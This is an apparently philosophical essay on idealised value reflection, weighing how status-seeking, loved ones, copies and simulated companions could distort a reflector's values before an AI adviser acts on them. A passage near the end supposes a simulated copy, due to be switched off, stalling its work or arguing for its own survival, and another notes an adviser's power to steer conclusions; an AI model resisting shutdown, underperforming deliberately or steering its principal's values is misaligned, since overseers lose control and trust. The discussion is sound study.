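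If other people had been watching, participants who could share would have had a direct way to show that they were trustworthy, so they would have had less to gain by condemning the stranger than participants who couldn't share. Nobody was watching, and participants would never meet the people involved. Yet those who couldn't share still reported more outrage, in experiments with 8,440 participants in total, and punished more, in experiments with 6,076. Jordan and Rand conclude that people often assume, as a rule of thumb, that their reputation is at stake, because in everyday life it usually is.

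Being thoughtful seems to help people notice when the rule doesn't apply, but only partly. In the anonymous punishment experiments, the chance to share affected punishment more among people who tended to rely on their first impulses than among people who tended to deliberate. There was no such pattern for outrage, which requires no sacrifice to express. A careful reflector might therefore stop making sacrifices for a reputation that she can't gain in an empty mansion, while her feelings continued to follow the old rule. This would still be a problem, because she relies partly on feelings such as outrage when she decides what to value.

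The participants had only just become anonymous and would soon return to a life in which people were watching. The habit might disappear after twenty years alone. But the reflector's isolation is also temporary. Once the pause ends, her family and friends may learn what values she has chosen, or guess them from what the AI adviser does. If she expects this, she has an audience even while she is alone. The adviser could promise to keep her specification secret, but she might still imagine what her friends would say about it.

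### The ghost's wish for status

Wei Dai raised a version of this problem with Carlsmith while discussing Carlsmith's essay on idealised values. He observed that people seem to use morality to cooperate, to attack rivals and to compete for status. He asked whether someone imagining her idealised self should place that self in a world where morality still has these uses.

Carlsmith answered that this is ultimately up to the person, like everything else about the procedure. He tends to begin with his solitary ghost, which is outside society and so isn't doing much direct signalling. But he conceded that the ghost starts with his current values, which he acquired in a society where people do use morality in the ways Wei Dai described.

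Wei Dai then asked whether the ghost inherits Carlsmith's desire for status, and how this would affect its thinking. Carlsmith said that at first it wants status as much as he does, but it can't get any in the normal way. It could try to impress a hypothetical audience of its peers, or win status for the Joe Carlsmith it left behind. He expects it would gradually lose interest in both, because from outside his body it would see that he is one creature among a great many. It could still take his wish for status into account when advising him, as Railton's Lonnie-Plus takes account of a thirst he doesn't share.

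Wei Dai wasn't persuaded. He saw no reason to imagine his idealised self losing interest in status unless there was some fact that he ought to idealise himself that way, and he knew of none. He remained unsure how idealisation should treat status.

Carlsmith's answer is a plausible prediction about himself, but a vainer person's ghost might spend centuries trying to impress imagined admirers. Even if everyone's ghost did lose interest in status, we would need a reason to count this as an improvement. The working definition provides one for anyone who, before becoming a ghost, would be glad for the view from outside to weaken her desire for status, but not for someone who thinks that earning the esteem of others is a large part of a good life. She could say that the ghost has lost sight of something important because it no longer lives among other people.

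### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who proposed HCH, would like to protect reflection from rivalry on a much larger scale. In a 2021 essay, he distinguishes deliberation (such as thinking about what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements) from competition (such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars). He fears that competition pushes people towards whichever ideologies spread best rather than views they really believe.

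People could agree to stop competing while they deliberate, but Christiano thinks this would be very hard, since they would have to halt any economic development that might give somebody an advantage later. He prefers to separate deliberation from competition. AI systems that do what their owners intend would earn money for them and protect them, while the owners took their time deciding what they wanted. If the AIs were competent enough, the conclusions people reached wouldn't depend much on the competition.

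Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side. Talking to others gives people new knowledge and helps them stay sane, but it also gives each speaker a motive to mislead the rest. He considers letting two people, Alice and Bob, deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They couldn't learn from each other then, and might find it hard to meet again because neither could be sure that the other hadn't become an adversary.

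Wei Dai replied that people think and speak largely because they need to signal intelligence, loyalty, wealth or other attractive qualities, which bring them status, careers, allies and mates. He asked what would happen to this motivation once AI assistants did the competing for them. This question is serious for a reflector who lives alone. A philosopher who spends three years on an article probably cares about the truth, but she may also want a job and hope to embarrass a rival. In the mansion, only her interest in the truth would motivate her. That interest might last a lifetime, or she might discover by the second winter that she had been working mostly to beat her rival.

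### Norms that drift like fashion

Wei Dai's other objection concerns standards of reasoning. Drawing on an idea he probably found in the economist Robin Hanson's writing, he suggests that beliefs, including beliefs about what counts as a good argument, work partly as signals, as clothes do. Fashions in clothes change without getting better or worse, because people dress to make an impression, and what impresses depends on what everyone else is wearing. Standards of reasoning might drift in the same way.

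Wei Dai uses this to explain how good standards could have spread. Some groups happened on especially effective standards by chance and did better than their neighbours. They conquered some of these neighbours, and others copied them to avoid conquest or to live as well. He thinks the standards of the European Enlightenment spread largely in this way. If so, people may never have learnt how to deliberate well without the pressure of competition. Once that pressure was gone, nothing obvious would stop their standards from getting worse.

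In this account, individuals compete for status within a group, which makes its standards drift. Competition between groups then eliminates the groups whose standards have become bad. People who share a mansion with the outside world on pause face only the first kind of competition. They can still impress one another, but no rival group will overtake them if they start to reason badly. With only a handful of residents, one charismatic person could also change the group's standards quite quickly. Someone who reflects alone faces neither kind of competition, so she won't follow a fashion, but nobody will notice if she becomes careless.

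Christiano had already conceded part of this. In his essay, he describes competition as an important check on deliberation and finds the thought of losing it scary, although on balance he still favours decoupling. He imagines a community whose standards of reasoning are so poor that it reaches insane conclusions about how to use its resources. Normally, more accurate groups would outcompete it, but without competition the only remedy might be to wait for somebody to "snap out of it".

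But Christiano thinks he and Wei Dai differ mainly in degree, over how many people would go wrong without competition. If only a few would, competition is a useful precaution, but if nearly everyone would, it is the only reason there has been any progress at all. Christiano sees little evidence that societies get permanently stuck with bad standards. He adds that violence and insecure property seem essential to many scenarios in which standards decline badly, and that a decoupled world would have less of both. Wei Dai grants that he has no direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to get because nobody can see into the far future. He points instead to decline around him. In local policy debates, he says, people had begun to judge arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and some people close to him had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen. He couldn't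 talk them out of it, and asked Christiano what he expected would change such people's minds.

Koestler left the Communist Party after about seven years, which is encouraging, but he left in 1938, while Stalin's show trials were under way in Moscow. A convert in the mansion would get no such news to make her doubt her beliefs.

The two men also roughly estimated how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly. Wei Dai thought it was easily more than 50%. Christiano guessed about 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. He thought competition might prevent about half of the easy failures, saving roughly five percentage points, but few of the hard ones.

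Neither man calculated these numbers from data. The numbers cover every way deliberation could fail, including persuasion by bad ideas and locking in a view too early, so they don't isolate the effect of signalling. Christiano thinks that locking in a poor view accounts for most of the easy failures. Still, the estimates show how widely two thoughtful people can disagree about whether to trust reflection without outside pressure.

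Christiano suggests that a careful person could supply some of the missing discipline herself. She would look for any choice that would make her lose out in a competitive world and ask whether she still endorses it. She can do this alone, but Christiano fears that most people aren't careful enough for it to be sufficient. He also mentions safer kinds of competition, such as states trying to be the best place to live. The mansion could have something similar if two households reflected separately and then looked for mistakes in each other's work. Each household's members would still want to look clever, but they would have a reason to catch errors that the other household had stopped noticing.

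### Purer values or stranger ones

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor takes up Wei Dai's point about competition and sees two possible effects of removing it. Without concern for status, people might reflect more carefully and reach purer conclusions. But competition might also protect them from values they couldn't motivate themselves to act on in ordinary life. Without it, their values could lose touch with what normally moves them, and might become more extreme and more open to idiosyncratic influences.

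People could become more extreme either by signalling or by ceasing to signal, probably because audiences differ. A circle of activists may admire whoever goes furthest, while a mixed group of neighbours and colleagues is more likely to find that person tiresome. Leaving the activists may therefore make a reflector more moderate, but leaving the neighbours may not. To predict how solitude would change her values, we would have to know whose approval she had been seeking beforehand.

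The protection Gloor describes also depends on who has to act on the values. If the reflector must live by them herself, she will soon find out whether she can. Suppose she concludes, after years alone, that everyone should give up every comfort for the sake of strangers in the distant future. Back in ordinary life, she would probably keep this up for a few weeks and then begin to wonder whether she had ever really believed it. She might just be weak-willed, but she might also have discovered that the conclusion was never hers. In the retreat, however, she hands her specification to the AI adviser. If the adviser acts on it, it will carry out her conclusion in full, without the fatigue or discomfort that might have made her question it. A trial period in which she had to live by her values before they became final would restore some of the protection, although her friends would be watching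 by then, and she might keep going only to impress them.

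## Sympathy for loved ones

A reflector's family could change her values even if she had no wish to impress them. Suppose she takes her sister Nora to the lakeside mansion. Nora keeps 20,000 laying hens in barns, and the reflector has never decided how much animal suffering should count. After several years of meals with Nora, the reflector concludes that keeping hens for eggs is fine if the farmer looks after them well, though she might have concluded that it is wrong if Nora hadn't been there.

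Nora could have influenced the reflector in three ways, one of which is by making her care more about Nora's welfare. If people stopped keeping hens, Nora would lose her farm, and this is hard to forget when Nora is sitting across the table. The reflector's opinion of hens may not have changed, but she is now weighing their suffering against a loss that seems larger to her.

After enough conversations about the farm, the reflector may also have come to share Nora's values, including her view of hens. Nora admires people who get up at five in all weathers, wants the land to stay in the family, and thinks a hen that has lived well is not wronged if it is killed when it stops laying.

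Or she may judge Nora's arguments more favourably than a stranger's. Nora says that barn hens suffer less than wild birds, most of which die young of cold, hunger or predators. The reflector finds this convincing. If an egg-industry lobbyist had said it, she would have asked for evidence, and might have noticed that the argument leaves out the option of not breeding the hens.

We can separate the three effects by changing the story. If Nora won the lottery and no longer needed the farm, concern for her income would stop affecting the reflector's conclusion, but the reflector would keep any values she had picked up from Nora. If the AI adviser had passed on the argument about wild birds without naming its author, Nora's charm couldn't have made it more persuasive. The effects can also work against each other. For example, Nora might hate sending old hens to slaughter. Sharing Nora's values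 would then make the reflector stricter about animals, while concern for Nora's income would make the reflector more lenient.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor worries about added sympathy for the values of loved ones, which sounds mainly like the second effect. But a person can also want someone's values to prevail without sharing them. A woman who doesn't care for roses might keep up her late father's rose garden because he loved it, which is closer to caring about him than to sharing his values. Gloor also mentions loved ones as a source of framing effects, which is closer to the third effect.

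Under the working definition, the third effect is the clearest distortion, because the reflector thinks the argument persuaded her when her fondness for Nora was part of the reason. The first effect usually isn't a distortion, for the same reason that love for a parent isn't, and the second is harder to classify.

### Hume's servant

Hume compares people to strings wound equally tight, so that the motion of one passes to the rest. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume raises this difference as an objection to his own theory that moral approval comes from sympathy. If the theory were true, our approval ought to fade with distance, yet we approve equally of the same qualities "in China as in England".

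Hume answers that we correct for distance. A beautiful face gives us less pleasure from twenty paces away, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful. Our own diligent servant may inspire warmer feelings than Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped to kill Caesar, but we don't conclude that the servant has the better character, because we know we would admire Brutus more if we were equally close to him. We judge both men from "steady and general points of view", which other people can take up too. If everyone judged only from their own position, Hume thinks, we could hardly discuss people's characters, and our own opinions would change whenever a stranger became a friend.

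This reason for correcting our sympathies should appeal to an anti-realist, because it doesn't depend on moral facts. The reflector has to hand over a single specification, so she has some use for opinions that don't vary with who she has been with recently. She could ask whether she would admire Nora's outlook if it belonged to a poultry farmer on the other side of the world whom she had never met.

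But taking the general point of view won't settle what she should think about hens. Hume says that once we leave our own position, we sympathise with those who have dealings with the person we are judging. Nora's customers and neighbours presumably speak well of her, but the reflector was trying to decide whether the hens should count too. Hume also admits that the correction often doesn't change our feelings, and that we sometimes correct only our language. The reflector might write in her specification that hens matter a great deal without really caring about them.

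The comparison with Brutus suggests another remedy. Hume imagines coming closer to Brutus without changing his affection for the servant. Similarly, the reflector could go on loving Nora and get closer to hens by keeping a few of her own by the lake.

### Smith's strangers

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagines someone who grows up without contact with other people. Such a person would have no more idea whether his feelings were good or bad than whether his face was handsome. Living with other people would give him the mirror he needs, because their faces would show when they shared his feelings and when they disapproved.

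The reflector grew up in company, so even when alone she can imagine being watched and judged. Smith calls the fair-minded judge we learn to imagine the impartial spectator. But he thinks we often need a real spectator to remind us of the imagined one, because in solitude we feel too strongly about whatever concerns ourselves, and overrate both the good we have done and the injuries we have suffered.

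Smith thinks the people who sympathise with us least do the most to improve our temper, so a friend's conversation helps but a stranger's helps more. He advises people in trouble to live among strangers and not to avoid even their enemies, and people who are prospering to seek out those who don't depend on them. Our moral feelings are most easily corrupted, he says, when "the indulgent and partial spectator is at hand" and the impartial one is far away. He gives the example of war, in which each citizen wants the approval of his compatriots, who hate the enemy as much as he does, while neutral countries are too distant for him to care what they think. People therefore admire an ambassador who dupes a foreign government, though they would despise the same trick in private life.

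In the mansion, Nora is an indulgent spectator, and anyone who might speak up for the hens is far away. Smith also thinks that loving and admiring people makes us want to resemble them, so the reflector might come to share Nora's values.

Most of his advice about strangers, though, concerns self-command, meaning how calmly someone bears good or bad luck. A stranger's visit may stop the reflector from crying over a broken leg without improving her moral judgement about poultry. The example of war is more relevant because it concerns justice, but the corrupting company there is a nation full of hatred, which is rather different from one affectionate sister.

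The reflector will also get to know the strangers she lives with, and after two years she will be fond of some and avoid others. The designers could replace them every few months, but she would then spend years among people she hardly knew, and might be lonely despite the company.

### An observer without a sister

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say roughly that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, and is consistent, disinterested and dispassionate. By the last two conditions Firth meant that the observer has no interests or emotions directed at particular individuals as such. He might favour hard-working people, or even sisters in general, but he couldn't favour Nora just for being Nora.

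Such an observer would never give Nora's income extra weight or judge her arguments leniently. But Firth was asking what makes acts right, whereas the reflector wants to know what she should value, and Nora is presumably among the things she values. If the procedure removes her love for Nora at the start, she can't use it to find out how much that love should count. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, reports the related complaint that such theories are circular because impartiality is already a moral ideal. Calling her love a bias would similarly beg the question because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "bias" is a loaded term that suggests we are right to exclude whatever it describes.

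A defender of Firth could say that the reflector went to the mansion partly to work out what she owes to strangers and animals, and that she needs a judge who isn't related to any of the parties for this. I expect many reflectors would agree. They could then consult an imaginary observer about hens, as they might consult the adviser, and still decide for themselves how much to favour their families.

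### One thought too many

Bernard Williams objected to moral theories that ask people to step back from their attachments. In an essay reprinted in *Moral luck* (Williams, 1981), he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist may want to show that a principle permits him to choose her. But if the husband thinks that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that her being his wife would be enough to motivate him.

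Williams thought that attachments of this kind give people a reason to go on living, so a morality that always required us to set them aside would undermine our interest in anything, including morality. In a later book he questioned the idea of a moral point of view, which The New York Review of Books describes as a thought experiment in which we set aside our personal aims and commitments. Firth's observer would be an extreme case of someone who takes this point of view.

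However, the husband has only seconds to act, while the reflector has years. He could dive in without thinking and still wonder later whether people may put their wives first. The philosopher Susan Wolf resists limiting Williams's point in this way. She suggests that even when he reflects later, a loving husband might not make his love conditional on morality's permission. If she is right, a reflector who is ready to stop favouring Nora as soon as a principle requires it may already love Nora less than Nora would hope.

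This is a good defence of caring more about Nora, but not of the reflector's leniency towards Nora's arguments, because she can love her sister without believing a weak claim about wild birds. It also does little to show whether she should adopt Nora's values, since the husband can rescue his wife without sharing her politics.

### Friends who change each other

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman defends this sort of influence in *Friendship and moral growth* (1989). She argues that friends let us learn from lives other than our own. When a friend tells us what happened to her and how it seemed at the time, we take it seriously because we trust her, even when it doesn't fit our principles. We can then test those principles against more experience than we could have ourselves. For instance, Nora might describe what it is like to kill a sick hen by hand, or to lie awake during a heatwave listening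 for the barn fans. The AI adviser could tell the reflector such things too, but the reflector might not have thought to ask.

On Friedman's account, friends teach us most when their lives differ from ours. Two sisters who grew up on the same farm may have less to learn from each other than either would from a friend who had spent years investigating slaughterhouses. Equality may matter too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that parents can't be friends with their young children because friendship is a relationship between equals. Friedman, however, means her account to include parents and children. If the farmer were the reflector's mother, it might be harder to learn from her without also obeying her.

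Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett made the stronger claim, in a 1998 paper, that close friends are distinctively open to being directed and interpreted by each other. For example, a man with no interest in ballet might go to see it because his friend loves it. If she teases him about always having to be right, he might begin to notice this in himself, or perhaps to play up to it. They think this openness is part of what friendship is, so someone whose friends couldn't change her would hardly have close friends. *Moral Issues in Friendship* (1991), a doctoral dissertation, similarly argues that people tend to merge their identities with those of their friends.

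Some experimental evidence supports this. In 1991, Arthur Aron and colleagues asked married people to decide quickly whether various traits described them. Participants answered more slowly when a trait was true of only one of the couple, as if they had to work out which of the two it belonged to.

If Cocking and Kennett are right, it may be hopeless to ask what the reflector would value without Nora's influence, because Nora has been influencing her since they were children. Living alone in the mansion would only prevent further influence. But further influence wouldn't necessarily be good for her. In a later paper, Cocking and Kennett argued that a perfectly good friendship can lead people into serious wrongdoing. Their example was a film in which a man helps his friend dispose of a body because he is an excellent friend.

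### Believing the best of a friend

Some philosophers think that friendship makes demands on our beliefs as well as our actions. In a 2004 example from Simon Keller, Eric goes to hear his friend Rebecca read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually mediocre. He would expect a stranger's poems to be mediocre too. Keller says that, as Rebecca's friend, Eric ought to be disposed to think well of hers, even if an impartial listener with the same evidence wouldn't. Sarah Stroud argued for a similar view in 2006. She held that when good friends hear that a friend has behaved badly, they question the story more closely than they would for a stranger, look for kinder explanations and tend to reach a more favourable conclusion.

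Both discuss beliefs about the friend herself, so neither implies that the reflector should believe whatever Nora says about hens. But here beliefs about Nora are hard to separate from beliefs about hens. If keeping hens is cruel, Nora has been cruel for thirty years. A sister who looks for a kinder explanation of Nora's conduct will end up looking for reasons to think that the hens don't mind.

Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff replied in 2018 that friends have no duty to overestimate each other. Friendship often causes people to do so, and we can mistake this common effect for a duty. I find this more plausible than Keller's view, since Eric can turn up, listen hopefully and clap without believing that the poems are good. Many people also love a relative whose work or opinions they think are wrong, and it would be odd to call them all bad relatives.

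If Keller and Stroud are right after all, the reflector can't be both a good sister and an unbiased judge of egg farming. That would give her a reason to have someone other than Nora present the case for keeping hens, but it wouldn't show that her leniency was harmless.

### What studies of closeness have found

Experiments on closeness and moral judgement have mostly tested how people respond when someone they love does something wrong. In 2020, Aaron Weidman, Ethan Kross and colleagues published ten studies with 2,847 participants. People expected to protect someone close to them who had committed theft or sexual harassment, particularly if the offence was serious, and often justified this by planning to discipline the person themselves. In the serious cases, participants were less protective when asked to think about the situation from a more distant perspective. This slightly supports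 Hume's method, although participants were only predicting what they would do.

Someone who would hide her brother from the police may still think theft is wrong. In 2022, Rachel Forbes and Jennifer Stellar studied moral judgements more directly and found that people judged wrongdoing less harshly when the culprit was close to them. Participants felt less anger than they would towards a stranger, but more shame and embarrassment themselves. The reflector might therefore judge Nora's farming leniently because she loves Nora, or because condemning it would make her ashamed of her family.

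These studies don't show whether loved ones change people's general values. Daughters provide a better test, since parents don't usually choose the sex of their children. Ebonya Washington reported in 2008 that, among members of the US Congress with the same number of children, those with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights. Mia Costa and colleagues later studied more recent Congresses and did not find a clear effect. Perhaps members now vote with their parties so reliably that their families make little difference, or perhaps the original result was partly due to chance.

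Even if the original result holds, it is unclear which of the three effects it shows. A congressman may vote differently because he worries about his daughter's future, because she has argued with him, or because he has come to share her outlook. A newborn daughter has no opinions about abortion law, so any effect she had at that age would have to come from his concern for her or from his noticing problems he had overlooked.

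Married couples often hold similar political opinions. John Alford and colleagues examined thousands of American couples in 2011 and concluded that this similarity came at least partly from whom people had chosen to marry, so spouses gradually converting each other would not fully explain it. A reflector who picks her own companions will probably also choose people who share her views. She may then leave the mansion agreeing with everyone in it because they already agreed with her when she invited them.

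### Meeting Suzy

In Carlsmith's example of how people acquire values in ordinary life, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and begin spending time with libertarians. He suggests that the outcome of idealised reflection might depend just as much on what a person happened to come across first.

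Suzy's influence is clearly both an accident and a normal way of forming values. You might have met someone else at the party and become a Quaker. The school you went to and the first philosophy book you picked up are also accidental but normal influences.

It is more useful to ask what Suzy contributed to each new value. She gave you a reason to open Seneca, but you can now read him and decide for yourself whether he is right. If you still agree with him after you and Suzy split up, you have some evidence that you weren't just trying to please her. Your politics may be more doubtful if you never compared libertarianism with anything else and just adopted the opinions you heard at dinner. In that case, Suzy's friends influenced you as any agreeable group would.

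A break-up is an imperfect test. You might drop Seneca because he reminds you of her, or keep him out of stubbornness. Five years in Delaware will also have changed you.

Most people who fall in love know that it will change them, and many look forward to it. If you accepted that love would change you when you met Suzy, the working definition doesn't count your interest in the Stoics as a distortion merely because it started with her. But you could welcome her influence on which books you read without wanting it to affect how carefully you judge their arguments.

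### Leaving Nora outside

The reflector could avoid all of this by going without her sister. Because of the pause, they couldn't even write to each other. This would prevent any new influence from Nora, but missing her might also affect the reflector's thinking.

Smith observed that people recover more easily from misfortunes that have no remedy. Time gradually calms someone whose friend has died, but a person who might still get back what she has lost keeps hoping and planning, and stays unhappy for longer. Nora would still be alive, and the reflector could see her again as soon as the reflection ended. If Smith is right, this hope could keep the loss painful for years.

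In that state she might cling to Nora's opinions out of loyalty, as some people keep up a dead parent's customs they used to complain about. She might even question them less than she would if Nora were there and they could argue about the hens, because it can feel unkind to disagree with someone who can't reply.

After twenty years, her attachment might have faded, and she might write a specification that would ruin her sister and feel no more reluctance than a stranger would. Firth's observer would presumably see this as an improvement. But when she said goodbye to Nora, she would probably have refused to let forgetting Nora shape her values, in which case the working definition counts the fading as a distortion. For someone like her, leaving loved ones out of the reflection may distort her values more than including them.

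She could also bring Nora and take some precautions. The adviser could give her arguments about animals without saying who made them, and she could write her conclusions while Nora was away on a long walk. These steps should make her less lenient towards Nora's arguments. They would do less about the values she had already come to share with Nora, because she would judge the arguments by those same values. She could at least ask Nora how much influence she wants to have. Nora might well answer that her sister should make up her own mind about the hens, and a reflector who had absorbed Nora's values would have to take that view seriously too.

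## Copies, simulated people and AI advisers as company

A reflector who wants to avoid both loneliness and twenty years with Nora could make her own companions. Depending on the proposal, she might live with copies of herself, simulations of other people, or an AI adviser that is always available. These companions needn't have a farm to lose or a reputation to protect. But a companion very like the reflector can't teach her much, and one who is different may sway her just as an ordinary housemate would.

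### One person and a very powerful computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out an unusually precise procedure of this kind. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of working out what to value instead of a list of values. The procedure starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain. We imagine this simulated person in an environment with enormous computing power, where she can think for centuries. The AI must then pursue whatever values she settles on, which she expresses as a utility function.

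Nobody has to run the simulation, but the AI would have to act on its best estimate of what the person would decide. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares the definition to "the number of primes" below some gigantic limit, which has an exact value even if nobody can calculate it. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the definition was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control one.

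The simulated person starts alone but needn't stay alone. Christiano later remarked that two parts of his proposal, headed "Finding Earth" and "Extrapolation", were a bit like Carlsmith's ghost civilisation. As the first heading suggests, someone with enough computing power could reconstruct Earth and consult the people on it, or live among them. So the procedure leaves one person to decide, while she is alone, who should be present. She might be so desperate for friends that she fills her world with them, or so used to silence that she invites nobody.

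*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that decisions about values are hidden in the details of the model. Hunger, for example, makes people less charitable and less able to think, which is a reason to leave it out. But the capacity to suffer seems to be part of what makes people sympathetic. The designers could compromise by letting the simulated person get hungry but not letting her decide anything until she has eaten. They would face the same choice about loneliness, which takes longer to relieve than hunger.

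### A civilisation of ghosts

Carlsmith's crowded ghost civilisation has its own realm outside the world and any technology it wants. The ghosts can create new people from scratch and alter their own minds. He hopes they would do this responsibly, and imagines many copies watching over any ghost trying something that might lead it badly astray.

One reader of his essay suggested a way to organise this. Several copies enter a locked room, follow a risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. A supervising copy reads it only if they all pass a lie-detector test in which they say they came across no dangerous ideas.

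The test would catch a copy who knew that the experience had corrupted her and wanted to hide it, but not one who had read Carlsmith's egoist novel and sincerely believed that it had helped her see the truth. If the novel exploits a weakness that all the copies share, they would all pass.

Christiano, in his comments on the essay, suggested a more gradual approach in which someone improves her situation in small steps, with each version of herself approving the next. He thought this would help with the most urgent and obvious problems, such as the threat of catastrophe, but would soon leave her with hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best. Small steps would keep the ghosts recognisable, but also similar to one another, which makes their approval less informative.

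### What a copy's agreement is worth

Suppose the reflector makes nine copies of herself and all ten agree that Nora's argument about wild birds is sound. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers would be. All ten went to the same school, read the same books and love the same sister, so anything that misled one of them probably misled the rest.

A standard result in statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose each person's judgement misses the right answer by some error. The errors average out to zero over many cases, and their variance, which is their average squared size, is s². Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, so that r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If we average the judgements of n people, the variance of the error is

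s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the n errors. The result contains the square of each person's error, which averages s², and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, each averaging rs². Dividing everything by n² gives the formula. Adding people shrinks the formula's second term but doesn't change the first, which comes from the errors they share.

If r is 0.9, the reflector and her nine copies have a variance of 0.91s², compared with s² for the reflector alone. Even unlimited copies would remove only 10% of the variance, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. The reflector would gain as much from one companion who was slightly less like her, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. If that correlation were 0.2, the companion would remove 40% of the variance.

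The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, because nobody has ever copied a person. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tried something similar by asking 428 people to guess facts, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asking them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. A second guess made immediately helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Copies might similarly become more useful after some years apart.

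The formula also assumes that there is a right answer. This is reasonable for the number of hens that die in a heatwave, but an anti-realist may deny it for the question of how much hens matter. If the reflector is asking what *she* values, the tendencies she shares with her copies may be part of her character rather than errors. Ten copies who reflected separately could then show her whether her conclusion depended on a bad night's sleep or on the order in which she read two books. Their agreement would be weak evidence that an argument is sound, but better evidence that her opinion of it is stable.

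### Living with oneself

It is hard to say whether a copy would make the reflector less lonely, because that depends on why she is lonely. A new copy shares all her memories, so it has no news to tell her. It might still be wonderful company if she feels lonely because nobody understands her, but it would probably help less if she misses a particular person, since the copy would miss that person too.

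Copies should become more interesting as their lives diverge. The reflector could send one to run a simulated hen farm for five years and another to investigate simulated slaughterhouses. They would come back with stories to tell and plenty to disagree about, which is closer to what Friedman values in a friend.

The copies would also have more reason to compete. They start with the reflector's desire for status, just as Carlsmith's ghost starts with his. Only one person can have the final say over the specification, and each copy remembers being the person entitled to it. The farmer might think the investigator had lost all sense of proportion, while the investigator might think the farmer had become callous. But they would find it difficult to show off to each other. If the farmer casually mentioned getting up at five, the investigator would know why she had said it, provided the original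 reflector had recognised her own habit of showing off.

Voting wouldn't necessarily settle their disputes. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that software can be copied exactly, quickly and easily, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. If every copy had a vote, the farmer could win by making a thousand more farmers. The reflector could prevent this by fixing the number of votes before she made the first copy, but she would then have to decide how to divide them between copies who might turn out very differently.

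In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor warns that people inside virtual experiments, including copies of the reflector, may not always want to cooperate. A copy could have good reason not to if, for example, the plan is to switch her off after she has written her report. She remembers agreeing to this, but she agreed when she expected to be the one who carried on. She might work very slowly, or conclude that the lives of copies matter a great deal. The reflector would find it hard to tell whether the copy had reached this conclusion by reasoning or because she wanted to live, and the copy might be right in either case. Letting the copies live on would remove the motive, but each experiment would then add to the number of people living alongside the reflector.

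### Simulated philosophers and a simulated Nora

Gloor's reflector can also talk to simulated historical figures and living philosophers. Hume left books and letters, so a good simulation could be accurate about the opinions he published. But if the reflector asked the simulated Hume about barn-kept hens, the AI adviser would have to make up an answer in his style. She might take the answer more seriously because it seemed to come from Hume, even though it was largely the adviser's guess.

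Researchers have begun to test how closely AI systems can imitate particular people. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, imitate each person using the interview. The simulations predicted people's answers to a long-running social survey about 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced those answers two weeks later. But in a 2025 project by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, simulated people's answers correlated with those of their human originals at only about 0.2 on average across 19 studies.

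A simulation may therefore do well on one set of questions and badly on another. Both projects also studied living people who could supply plenty of information about themselves. Neither tested whether a long argument would change a simulation's mind when it would change the real person's, which matters more for a companion than survey answers do.

Someone also has to choose whom to simulate. The reflector would probably begin with philosophers she has heard of, most of whom left a lot of writing. A random sample of everyone who ever lived would be less biased towards writers, but many of those people thought slavery was normal. Carlsmith's ghosts can also invite people who never existed. This makes the choice harder, because almost any moral view has some possible person who could defend it brilliantly and charmingly. Choosing among such people would be very close to choosing the view, so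 an AI adviser that drew up the shortlist would have much of the power to decide which view the reflector adopts.

A simulation detailed enough to think and feel like a person would presumably have interests of its own. A simulated Bentham might want to go on living, to see his friends and to influence the specification. The reflector might want to impress him, and after a few years she might grow fond of him. She would then face the same pressures she had hoped to avoid by not inviting anyone.

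A shallow imitation has nothing to lose, but it could still affect the reflector. Suppose the adviser builds a simulated Nora, without any feelings, to keep her company. When the reflector suggests that egg farming is wrong, the simulation produces tears. If she changes her mind only because she believes somebody is sad, the working definition counts this as a distortion. The tears may move her even if she knows nobody is sad, as happens to people at the theatre. And if the adviser had only the reflector's memories to work from, the simulation would mostly reflect her own idea of her sister. It could hardly describe parts of Nora's life that the reflector had never asked about.

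### Why an adviser can't be completely neutral

The AI adviser is supposed to be neutral but, as Gloor concedes, it needs some philosophical method, and its choice of method affects the conclusions. If the reflector asks how much a hen's suffering should count, the adviser could start with a description of what happens in a barn during a heatwave or with the principle that equal suffering matters equally. It also has to decide whether to treat the reflector's feeling that people matter more as evidence or as a bias, and knowing everything about hens wouldn't settle that.

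The adviser could explain several methods and let her choose. It would still have to decide which to include, how much time to give each and what to say first. Gloor calls these choices free parameters in the AI's reasoning, meaning that they aren't settled by its designers' instruction to be neutral.

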